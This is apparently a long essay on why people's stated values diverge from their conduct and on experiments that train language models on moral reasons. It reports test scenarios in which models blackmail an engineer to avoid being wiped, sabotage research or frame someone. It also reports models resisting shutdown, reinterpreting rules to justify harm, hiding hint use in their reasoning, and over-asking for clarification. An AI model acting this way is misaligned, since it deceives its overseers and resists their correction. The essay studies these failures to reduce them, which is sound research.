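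FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave each of 20 people £20 and told them that a stranger in another room was about to get 20 painful electric shocks. Paying £1 cancelled a shock, and paying less weakened it. At the end, a random multiplier could turn whatever money they had left into as much as £200. Participants had met the stranger and felt a mild shock themselves, and after each choice they watched a film of the stranger's hand reacting. The stranger was working with the researchers, who had recorded the films beforehand. The researchers excluded four people who doubted the set-up. On average, participants kept £12.52, and all 20 kept something.

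Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said what they would do. On average they said they would keep £1.53, and only 7 per cent said they would keep anything. Few people expect participants to do more harm when the shocks are real. When FeldmanHall and colleagues asked 88 others for a prediction, 74 per cent thought participants would do less.

The comparison probably makes the gap look larger than it is. The written version asked people whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it. The average and spread of their answers match what we would see if two people kept everything and the other 24 kept nothing, so people seem to have had no way to choose to stop only half the shocks. But people in the real version kept well over half their money on average, and the wording of the question can hardly explain the whole gap.

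A second experiment made the imaginary version increasingly lifelike. In the most detailed form, 15 people met the stranger, felt the sample shock and made all 20 choices, knowing that the money and the shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as the people who had played for real. FeldmanHall and colleagues think that a bare description gives people little to base their choices on except the rule against hurting others. If so, an interviewer who takes a nurse through a situation in detail may get an answer closer to what she would do. However, these 15 people had nobody to protect, and some may have treated the task as a game about keeping the money.

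### Mice, then people

Real conduct isn't always more selfish than people's answers suggest. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, showed students two cages wired to a shock machine. In 20 seconds, five mice would get a very painful shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to a single mouse instead. Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16 per cent let the five mice take the shock. Among 83 who only imagined it, the figure was 34 per cent. (No mouse got a shock, and the students on average thought it slightly more likely than not that none would.)

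The students had also rated ten standard dilemmas a week or two earlier, such as whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several. Their ratings didn't predict who pressed the button, but students who approved of such sacrifices had fewer doubts and less discomfort about the decision. A learner that had only the ratings could have predicted something about how the students would feel, but the ratings wouldn't have helped it predict what they did.

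Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, object that the mouse experiment did not collect moral judgements, since a student can press the button while thinking it wrong. Judgement and choice also differ in people's answers on paper. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 people either judged whether an act was acceptable or said whether they would do it. Their relationship to the victim affected what they said they would do more than what they judged acceptable. An account may switch between "I would" and "one should" in the same paragraph, and a learner that treats the two as equivalent will find contradictions that aren't there.

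The mouse experiment could also have missed a weak link between ratings and conduct. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, calculated that the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fairly small link. A larger study, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), found a link. Its 794 participants chose whether a real, painful shock would go to two people or to a third person instead, and their answers to imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted what they did. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in an essay for a general audience, *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

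Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, found that old answers to imaginary dilemmas can help predict real choices. He traced 301 people who had answered such dilemmas four or five years earlier and had them decide which other participants would lose a one-dollar bonus. People who had consistently chosen to save the greater number of lives were more likely to save the greater number of bonuses. The stakes were tiny and nobody risked their own dollar, so the experiment provides little evidence about choices where the chooser has something to lose.

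In the experiment with human volunteers, participants faced the choice twice, and about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. One explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." A learner that saw only his choices, first sacrificing one person to spare two and then doing the reverse, might conclude that he had no settled values, when he had been trying to be fair.

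### The coin

Acts can also be for show. Batson, Kobrynowicz and colleagues (1997, *In a very different voice*) asked students to choose one of two tasks for themselves and leave the other to another participant. One task offered a reward and the other was dull. When the researchers said nothing about morality, 16 of 20 students took the better task, and only one said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do.

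In the next experiment the researchers suggested flipping a coin. Ten of the 20 students did, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. A fair coin would favour at least nine people out of ten only about 1% of the time, so several of them must have ignored the result or decided afterwards what heads had meant.

It isn't clear how honest they were with themselves. In *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) found evidence that people protect their self-image by not comparing their behaviour with their standards. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, a later paper reporting experiments with 256 people, suggests conscious pretence, because people accepted the coin only when they could fudge the outcome. Others may have flipped sincerely hoping to win fairly, and looked for an excuse only when they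 lost.

A record of any one of these students would read "flipped a coin, took the better task", which looks like exemplary conduct. The cheating is visible only in the total, which doesn't show who cheated. A learner that relies on actions over words because actions are harder to fake therefore still needs information about who was watching.

### Professors of ethics

Studying ethics for a living does not seem to close the gap between what people say and what they do, at least on eating meat. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 professors of ethics, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the professors in other departments. But 37 per cent of the ethicists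 reported eating such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the professors in other departments.

The professors' opinions about eating meat were connected with what they ate, however. In a 2011 draft, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, 27 per cent of the ethicists who thought eating meat was bad had eaten it at that meal, compared with 52 per cent of those who didn't. Opinions about answering students' emails had no such connection with behaviour. When the researchers sent the professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students, those who thought that failing to answer students consistently was wrong replied to 63 per cent of them, and the others to 61 per cent. Of the 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email, only 31 per cent answered all three. Some said later that they had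 been thinking of students whose names they knew.

Schwitzgebel and Rust's *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014) combined 17 measures, including voting, giving blood and leaving rubbish behind at conferences. Ethicists fell short of the relevant norm 30.1 per cent of the time, and other philosophers 31.0 per cent. Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They concluded that ethicists had stricter views but "did not differ in their moral behavior or attitude-behavior consistency", as quoted in Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical*. The German-speaking ethicists were, however, more likely to be vegetarian. FORRT's *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the replication's result as mixed.

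These surveys compare different people, so they can't show how studying ethics affects anyone. Perhaps ethicists would have behaved worse without it. The surveys do suggest that a corpus of accounts by people who reason well about ethics would contain better arguments than other accounts, but wouldn't necessarily record better behavior.

### When a change of mind changes conduct

Experiments that change people's intentions show cause and effect more clearly. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions to do something. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. Intentions mattered less when people had little control over what they did, when others might react, and when they could act out of habit. All three conditions apply to a nurse who means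 to be frank on a busy ward with a family in the corridor.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tested whether moral argument changes what students do in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, joined a 50-minute discussion, and could also watch a video. The researchers then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. In the meat group, 43 per cent agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 per cent in the charity group.

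The researchers couldn't tell which part of the teaching made the difference, and it may have been the video. But receipts show what people bought, not what they say they bought, so this is good evidence that an hour or so of ethics teaching can change behavior a little. The gap between what people say and what they do therefore exists partly because they act on their values late or only to some extent, which makes it harder to dismiss stated values as mere talk.

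### One nurse, two records

Suppose that the nurse's history had been different, and that she wrote this (the passage and the figures that follow are invented):

> You have to tell patients the truth. Families mean well, but it isn't their news. I had a man once who worked it out from the way his wife was folding his shirts, and he never forgave her for not saying.

The ward's records show that when no relative had objected, she told 19 of the 20 patients who asked, compared with 2 out of 10 when a relative had. She doesn't mention those ten patients in her account.

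The noisily rational model turns these figures into values. With β set to 1, the advantage of telling over silence is the natural logarithm of the number of times she told divided by the number of times she didn't. That gives 2.94 when nobody objects and −1.39 when somebody does, so an objection takes away 4.33:

advantage of telling = 2.94 − 4.33 × (family objects)

The last term is 4.33 if the family objects and 0 if it doesn't. A learner that sees only her acts will read this as a ranking in which a family's wishes outweigh a patient's question. But she may have respected the family's wishes, or she may have dreaded a scene. Only the first is something she values:

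4.33 = weight she gives to the family's wishes + effect of pressure on her

The nurse's actions determine the total of 4.33 but not how it is divided. If her account is candid, nearly all of it is pressure. If she wrote what nurses are supposed to write, nearly all of it may instead be respect for families, or for their power to complain.

| What the learner has | What it concludes | What it does when the next patient asks and her son objects |
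|---|---|---|
| Only her account | A patient's right to know outweighs a family's objection | Tells her |
| Only her acts | A family's objection outweighs a patient's question | Stays silent |
| Both, assuming her silences were lapses | She values telling and gives way under pressure | Tells her |
| Both, assuming her account was for show | She values peace with families and professes something else | Stays silent |
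| Both, with neither assumption | She says one thing and does another | Cannot settle it from the records |

The learner with both records is better off because it can detect that something is wrong and stop to ask. But however many more patients and essays it had, it could not determine whether the mistake lay in her conduct or her principle without what Armstrong and Mindermann called a normative assumption.

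### The case for her conduct

The nurse could easily write that patients deserve the truth, but she had to face a family each time she acted on it. The people who imagined giving up their £20 were generous, but they had no real money at stake. Longer conversations don't necessarily help, since the two-hour life interviews didn't improve predictions of how people played games for money. A learner can reasonably judge how much someone cares about something by what she gives up for it.

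People also sometimes act better than their stated principles. Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) discusses an example from Mark Twain's novel. Huck believes that helping his friend Jim escape from slavery is stealing, and that he ought to turn Jim in. When the chance comes, he can't do it, and he blames himself for being weak. An AI that learned Huck's stated values and treated his failure to follow them as a mistake would send Jim back to his owner.

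The nurse's silences might be like that. Some of the eight patients may have asked in a way that begged for reassurance, and she may have noticed, although her slogan about the truth makes no exception for them. A rule learned from her essay would then be cruder than her practice. But if this fully explained her silences, we would expect her to stay silent with such patients even when their families didn't object. When no family objected, she told 19 out of 20 patients.

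### The case for her words

People often do what they think they shouldn't, which philosophers call weakness of will. The nurse may have been tired, or afraid of a complaint that her manager wouldn't defend her against. If she was afraid, a model that learned from her actions would copy the effects of that fear, which would be strange because a text-based assistant doesn't have to face the son in person.

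Economists have a similar worry about reading preferences from choices. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish the preferences that best explain what people do from those that represent their real interests. They list five conditions in which the two are likely to differ:

- People end up with an option by doing nothing.
- The choice is complicated.
- They have little experience of it.
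- Someone else is trying to sway them.
- The costs and benefits come at different times.

Many employees stay in whatever pension scheme their employer enrols them in by default, but this doesn't by itself show that they prefer it.

Most of the list fits the nurse's silences. Saying nothing requires no action, a family is pressing her, and speaking is immediately unpleasant while the benefit to the patient comes later. Inexperience is less of an excuse, since she has met this situation ten times. Beshears and colleagues also suggest remedies, such as making people choose actively. A ward could ask her to record, for each patient who asks, whether she has decided to tell and why, so that staying silent would at least be a decision.

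People can set a high standard in their stated values when they don't expect to have to live by it. In Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey, ethicists who thought that a typical professor should give to charity recommended 5.9 per cent of income on average, and those who had given anything reported giving 3.7 per cent. They may have fallen short of a sound standard, or they may have named a figure that they would have lowered after trying to live on what was left. The nurse expresses strong views in her essay, but she usually avoids telling families what they don't want to hear and has tried it only twice. Someone who has done it many times may have learned things about when and how to do it that she has not.

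### Wanting to want something else

A third answer is to favor the value the person would endorse after thinking about both. Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of this in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), where he argues that people have desires about their own desires. His example is an addict who craves a drug and also wants to be free of the craving. When the craving wins, the addict takes the drug against his will, in the sense that he has sided with the desire to be free of it. A second addict may take just as much and be content with the craving, so a record of what each took would not distinguish them.

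Under this idea, the nurse's eight silences were the mistake if she looks back and wishes she had been braver, and her essay was the mistake if she thinks she was right to wait and the essay was too simple. Neither the essay nor the ward's records show which she believes. The essay states a rule about patients without mentioning her own failures to follow it, and the records don't include what she thought afterward.

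An interviewer could show the nurse both records and ask her about the difference. This is probably the most useful approach, but her answer would be another statement, which may be no more reliable than the ones people gave in the choice-blindness experiments. If the interviewer lays out ten cases, she may defend what she did because she feels accused. Her answer may also depend on which arguments she has just heard, as people's verdicts on Julie and Mark did.

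Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) raises a deeper objection. A desire about a desire is still only a desire, and it isn't obvious why it should have more authority than the one it is about. Huck wishes he were the sort of boy who could turn Jim in, so Frankfurt's test wrongly implies that his conscience should prevail and Jim should be turned in. To get the right answer, we have to imagine Huck knowing more and questioning what the town had taught him. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a similar goal for AI, namely what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Nobody can observe what that would be, so whoever builds the system has to guess, and their own values may well influence the guess.

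Some actions show more clearly than others what people endorse. The nurse might ask her manager to require staff to answer patients' questions whatever relatives say. She would be calmly choosing to limit what she could do later under pressure, and the request would take more effort than writing an essay and more thought than staying silent in the corridor. If she instead argued against such a rule when a colleague proposed it, that would be a reason to doubt her essay.

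A learner could also look at how the nurse behaves when the pressure changes. Suppose a senior colleague took over all dealings with families, and the nurse then told 9 out of 10 patients whose relatives had objected. By the same calculation, the effect of an objection would drop from 4.33 to about 0.7, which suggests that most of it had been pressure. But the nurse might be telling patients because her senior colleague expects it, which would be another form of pressure. Deciding which influences distort her values and which help her act on them is again a moral judgement. The nurse can help make it, and so can her patients, who have more at stake than she does.

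## Training models on reasons and testing what they do

The nurse wrote firmly about honesty and then kept quiet when families objected. A language model trained on thousands of accounts like hers could likewise explain why patients deserve the truth but still deceive someone when a lie would help it finish a task. To find out, researchers have to train a model on reasons and then test how it acts when bad conduct would help it reach a goal. Several groups have done this, mostly with reasons that other language models wrote.

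### Ten thousand refusals

Anthropic tests its models in fictional situations that tempt them to misbehave. In one, a model that handles a company's email reads that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. The model can accept being wiped or threaten to expose the affair. In two other tests, the model has a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average.

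Kutasov and colleagues first tried showing the model what it should have done. They had Claude invent situations much like the tests and kept about 10,000 responses in which it resisted the temptation. These came to 30 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). After training on them, Sonnet 4 still misbehaved 15 per cent of the time, a small gain from so many examples that closely matched the tests.

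They then generated new responses with an added instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty. They deleted the instruction before training the model on the responses. The decisions in the new responses were still right, but the responses discussed the ethics of the situation at more length. Training on responses generated with the best instruction they tried reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent.

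The first set of responses also gave some reasons, so the comparison is between a little moral reasoning and a lot of it. In one example from the first set, a model that assesses damaged fishing boats works through its goals at length and then refuses to sabotage a rival system because sabotage would compromise its integrity. In an example from the second set, the model reasons more about its obligations and about how it could object openly to an unfair decision.

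### Advice to someone else

In the most successful training data, Claude advised users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round some form of oversight. Claude did not face the dilemma itself. In one conversation, a security specialist at an electricity network asks whether automatic defences should be able to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why other people should share the decision, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals.

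| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Size | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | none | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with right decisions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies, with right decisions and fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
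| Advice without the final rewriting | not reported | 19% |

A model trained on three million tokens of advice did as well on the three tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of near-copies of them. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated assessment of its conduct. This broader result matters more than the test scores, because a model can learn to pass a test by practising on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests but still misbehaved in less familiar situations more often than later models.

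Claude produced the advice by writing a response and then rewriting it while consulting the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a long document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19 per cent (the last row of the table), although the unrewritten responses were also advice, and Claude had been told to follow the constitution when writing them. So including explanations wasn't enough to help much. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, recommendations, tone and attention to detail together, and we can't tell from the experiment which mattered.

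Anthropic was also testing its own models with its own tests. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they warn that other developers may get different results. Training on reasons also didn't account for all of the progress they report, because adding descriptions of software tools to existing training conversations reduced misconduct somewhat, even though the model never needed the tools.

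### Stories with an inner life

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents written by Claude, before the models had learned to hold conversations. The documents were blog posts, podcast transcripts and essays about the constitution, along with fiction about AI systems that live up to it. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. (The starting rate is higher than in the table because it covers only the blackmail test and these models had little other safety training.) The advantage lasted through a further round of reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

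Kutasov and colleagues included these stories because they narrate what characters think, which the earlier story-based reward systems discarded. In about 12,000 of them, the AI character handles difficult conversations calmly, sets limits and deals with self-criticism. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, though many were about ordinary conversations and none specifically targeted blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological detail mattered, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.

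*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also tested documents and stories about well-behaved AI systems, and found a similar effect. According to the summary in *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), such data cut one measure of misalignment from 45 to 9 per cent, but later training weakened the effect.

Kutasov and colleagues asked their models some questions in two ways, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the answers differed. They take this as a sign that the model has not fully adopted the character of Claude. It may be able to describe Claude's values accurately without sharing all of them. The difference remained when they added good examples of the model answering for itself, and they found it even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that behaves much better. Sonnet 4 had also misbehaved more when a test gave the AI another name.

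### The same taste in cheese

Someone who prefers cream cheese to Brie may like affordable things, or American things, or just cream cheese. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this ambiguity to test what reasons add to examples. They trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American culture. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese.

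The two models generalized differently from those conversations. On subjects such as art, transport and fashion, the first consistently preferred the more affordable items. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained only on the documents, without the cheese conversations, showed these effects less strongly, so the conversations also contributed to them.

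The nurse's act raised the same difficulty, because it was equally consistent with honesty, respect for autonomy and obedience to hospital rules. The cheese experiment shows that giving a model a reason can determine how it extends an ambiguous example to new cases, even if the reason is false. The researchers made up both explanations, and each model learned the one it was given. If the nurse says she acted out of respect for autonomy but was really following the rules, a model trained on her account may show concern for autonomy in cases where she would have shown none. That could be an improvement, but the model would not have learned the value she acted on.

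Li and colleagues then tried the method on two larger models from Alibaba, using tests similar to Anthropic's. Their documents explained why a model shouldn't cling to its own survival and drew partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Training on the documents and then on example conversations cut misconduct from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to these results.

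They compared the method with a version of deliberative alignment, a technique OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024 that teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. Training on example conversations with this kind of reasoning left misconduct at 48 per cent in the first model and 14 per cent in the second. Li and colleagues copied only the first stage of deliberative alignment, though, and the advantage of their method shrank with more data. With as many as 80,000 example conversations, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misconduct under either method, so the test was too easy to tell them apart.

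In the LessWrong discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one reader worried that a model which already has some idea of what it is might treat the documents as a role to play. Someone replied that models are normally trained on the documents before any training in conversation. The misconduct tests were the exception, since they used models that had already been trained in conversation, so the experiment can't rule out that those models were playing a role.

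### Rules with and without explanations

Developers can also respond to a failed rule by writing more detailed rules. Li and colleagues compared this with explaining the existing rules. They wrote three documents that shared the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the values behind them, and the third instead added many subrules, until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misconduct.

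Explanations were better at preventing one fault, reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20 per cent of cases when it had learned only the rules, 12 per cent with subrules, and 2 per cent with explained values. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

A hypothetical hospital rule shows why an explanation might help. Suppose an assistant has learned that it must not discuss a prognosis unless a doctor is available. A dying woman asks whether she will recover, and the assistant says she will, because the truth would count as discussing her prognosis. If the assistant had also learned that the rule exists so that patients get their medical questions answered properly, it would be harder to use the rule to justify a lie. The explanation could also help with cases that no subrule covers, though the difference between 12 and 2 per cent comes from one kind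 of test and may not hold elsewhere.

### Learning to recite first

A team at Google DeepMind had a harder time with the method. Its informal research update, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, describes an attempt to give Gemini 3 Flash a list of good traits. Example conversations improved the model's conduct in all four safety tests, by mild to significant amounts. Documents about the traits helped in most of the tests, but only after many weeks of work without good results. The team's early models could list the traits when asked about important values but did not reliably show them in conversation.

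Repeated patterns in the training text caused some odd behaviour. The team had written examples in which the model asks a user to clarify a vague request. Each was sensible, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Many of the documents also had the same plot, in which someone criticises Gemini and then realises that it was right. The team suspects that this repetition made the intended lesson less clear.

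Recorded accounts could also cause the first problem, because many of them come from quarrels and complaints. A model trained only on examples that call for moral concern may learn to raise moral concerns in every conversation, even when someone only wants to know the visiting hours. The Google DeepMind team reduced such problems by mixing in ordinary conversations, and the same should work for human accounts.

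### From model-written reasons to the nurse's own

Training on advice, essays and stories changed what models did in situations that the training text had not described. This is encouraging for recorded accounts, because it answers the objection that training on words only teaches a model to talk. However, models wrote the reasons in that text to a standard that a developer had chosen, so the reasons were not records of anyone's decisions. In Anthropic's case, rewriting the reasons to fit the standard accounted for most of the effect.

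The nurse's account would not meet such a standard. She half-promised something she didn't intend to do, treated two patients differently, and regrets how the son found out. A developer could have a model rewrite her account until it expressed only approved reasons. This might improve the trained model's conduct but would remove the details that made her account worth collecting. If the developer trains on the original account instead, the model may learn from her uncertainty and mistakes, or it may learn to make half-promises. The Anthropic results don't show which is more likely.

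A direct test could use a thousand real decisions by nurses, each with the reason the nurse gave. Researchers would train four copies of the same model. The first would get only the decisions, the second the decisions with the nurses' own reasons, and the third the decisions with reasons written by a language model. The fourth would get each decision with a reason that a different nurse gave for a different case. All the reasons would have to be about the same length.

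The fourth copy tests whether moral language helps by itself. If it behaved as well as the second, any benefit from the nurses' reasons would not come from explaining their decisions. If the third did better than the second, researchers could ask whether the model-written reasons were wiser or just clearer. The tests would also have to cover settings very different from a hospital, since all four copies might behave equally well on the ward.

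### Rewarding good arguments

A developer could also let a model produce its own reasons and reward the good ones. An and Du (2026) did a simple version of this in *MoralReason* with the small model Qwen3-4B. They wanted it to decide dilemmas according to one of three moral theories. Utilitarianism judges acts by how much good they produce, deontology by whether they respect duties, and virtue ethics by the character they express. Claude Sonnet 4 had reasoned through each dilemma under each theory and picked an answer.

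An and Du trained the model on 119 dilemmas in which utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics disagreed, and tested it on 50 others. In training, the model gained 3 points for the answer that fitted the chosen theory, lost 1 for the other answer, and lost 3 if its decision was unclear. It could also earn up to 2 points for using words associated with the theory. An and Du scored the model's fit with each theory, with the three scores adding up to 1. Training for utilitarianism raised its utilitarian score from 0.21 to 0.96, and training for deontology raised its deontological score from 0.21 to 0.66. Training for virtue ethics did not improve on the starting score of 0.59.

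The model clearly learned something that carried over to new dilemmas, although these came from the same collection as the training dilemmas. An and Du also reported each model's best score on the test dilemmas during training, which makes the results look better than a single final test would. The deontology score, for example, peaked halfway through training and then fell. Because every model earned points for both its choices and its vocabulary, the experiment can't show whether the vocabulary helped it choose.

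In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind reported a more ambitious attempt in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that no act could satisfy both conflicting duties. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the viewpoint of an assigned moral theory, then judged them in pairs for which was better argued. Training rewarded the model for writing arguments that won.

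The model judged arguments reasonably well. On pairs of arguments written by people, it agreed with human ratings 78.5 per cent of the time when it gave the same verdict whichever argument came first. The researchers hoped that a model that learned to argue better would also judge better, so they tested it on other moral questions before and after training.

| What the model did | Before | After |
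|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on a difficult dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with the narrator, whichever person in a conflict was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the way a user had framed a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent and more direct. It used "must" and "should" much more, and "because" and "though" less. But it became slightly worse at fables and still tended to agree with whoever was telling the story. For example, it might firmly support the daughter who told the buyer about the accident if she asked for a verdict, and just as firmly support her father if he described the same afternoon.

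De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts adopts the most readily available premise, usually the user's. Training on novels didn't prevent this. A version trained on invented dilemmas gained about as much consistency, though it sided with narrators somewhat more often. The study used one small model, which graded its own answers, and trained each version only once. Still, it gives developers a good reason not to treat a well-argued answer as a sound one. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's results, because Anthropic chose both the decisions and the reasons in its training data, whereas this method rewarded whichever argument won.

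### Values that wear off

Developers usually keep training a model after it has learned a value. Seawell and colleagues tested how further training affected a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already trained on 3,000 artificial texts about compassion for animals. Before the further training, it scored 60.2 per cent on 30 English questions about the treatment of animals. After training on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, it scored 35.7 per cent. After the same amount of training on programming instead, it scored 65.2 per cent, which was not significantly different from its original score.

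One question came from a farmer with several hundred wild horses on his land. The model trained for helpfulness answered with the costs of a cull and the permits he would need. The model trained on programming also suggested culling, but it mentioned the ethical problems and described fertility control and rehoming.

The helpfulness training may have made the model worse in general, not just less compassionate, because its score on the benchmark's control questions also fell, from 56 to 22 per cent. When Seawell and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of examples, scores on the animal questions fell with both kinds of data, to 15 per cent with helpfulness data and 30 per cent with programming data.

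Anthropic's models retained their earlier lessons after reinforcement learning, but that training also aimed at harmless conduct and so supported those lessons. Seawell and colleagues' later training did not reward concern for animals. A value taught through nurses' accounts could fade in the same way if developers next trained the model to give quick, agreeable answers, so they would need to repeat their tests of conduct after every stage of training.

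### What models profess and what they choose

Some researchers have looked for a gap between stated and enacted values in ordinary models, without training them further. For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) built the VALACT-15K dataset from 3,000 Reddit posts that asked for advice. In one, a separated parent is upset that her son's father plans to take the boy to his new partner's house without discussing it first. Language models wrote possible responses to each post, one for each of ten basic values such as security, power and benevolence. Each question in the dataset offered four of these responses.

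Ten models and 47 people chose between the responses and also completed a standard questionnaire about their values. The values in their questionnaire answers correlated only weakly with the values expressed in their choices (0.41 for people and 0.32 for models). Each correlation compares scores on just ten values, so the difference between people and models means little.

"Enacted" also has a weak sense here, since nobody had to carry out the response they chose, such as ringing the boy's father. The study compares two kinds of answer on paper, and these can differ considerably from what people do when money or another person's pain is at stake. The choices may also depend on which response is the best advice. Proposing a calm talk about the earlier agreement is sensible whether one cares most about security or benevolence. This would help explain why the ten models made almost identical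 choices overall, and why the average person's pattern of choices had a correlation of 0.99 with theirs.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side every time, the two rankings often disagreed. For one large Llama model, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers left those answers out.

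When the models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they declined so often that few decisions were left to rank. The low correlation doesn't show that these models state one set of values and act on another. "It depends" is a reasonable answer to whether honesty matters more than kindness, and particularists would say it is the only correct one. Summarizing the gap between what a model says and does in a single number hides this, because it means assuming that the model has one fixed ranking to act on.

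Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before presenting the dilemmas. This did not reliably make the models' choices match their rankings, and the Claude models' choices matched less well than before. A list of values, even a model's own, seems to be a poor guide to particular decisions. The nurse would probably have the same trouble if she were given a ranking of 16 values before seeing the patient.

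### Is the written reason the real one?

A model that behaves well and gives good reasons may not be acting on those reasons. Researchers can test this as Nisbett and Wilson tested shoppers, by planting an influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, so the rates may differ for current ones.

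Many models write out private reasoning before they answer, and training can also change how that reasoning relates to the public answer. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded only the answers, partly because rewarding the reasoning might teach a model to write whatever pleases the judge. The reasoning got shorter, the answers got longer, and the overlap in wording between the two fell by 35 per cent. When they trained the reasoning as well, the overlap hardly changed. Two texts can give the same reasons in different words, so this doesn't prove that the answers had become less honest, but the researchers warn that the method could separate a model's stated justification from its verdict.

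The studies by Anthropic measured conduct, so they don't settle the matter. The reasoning in the training data was the explanation a user would see, and Kutasov and colleagues had turned off the model's private thinking when they generated it. Training on those explanations made blackmail rarer, but it may have done so either by giving the model reasons that it now acts on or by making it behave more like the kind of character who gives such reasons. The difference often doesn't matter, but it could in an unfamiliar situation where acting on the reasons would lead to a different choice than following the character's habits.

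Li and colleagues found that training a model on documents that explained the reasons, then on example conversations without written-out thinking, led to less misconduct than training on conversations with written-out thinking alone. Developers may therefore be able to teach a model reasons without training it directly on what its private thinking should look like, which could protect the evidence that thinking provides.

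Researchers can also use contrasting cases to check a model's stated reasons. Suppose a model answers that it would tell the dying woman the truth because she has already asked twice. If researchers remove those questions from this case and many like it, and the model still gives the same answer, the questions probably didn't decide it. The nurse would remember her first answer and might try to be consistent with it, but researchers can give each version to a fresh copy of the model that has no memory of the others.
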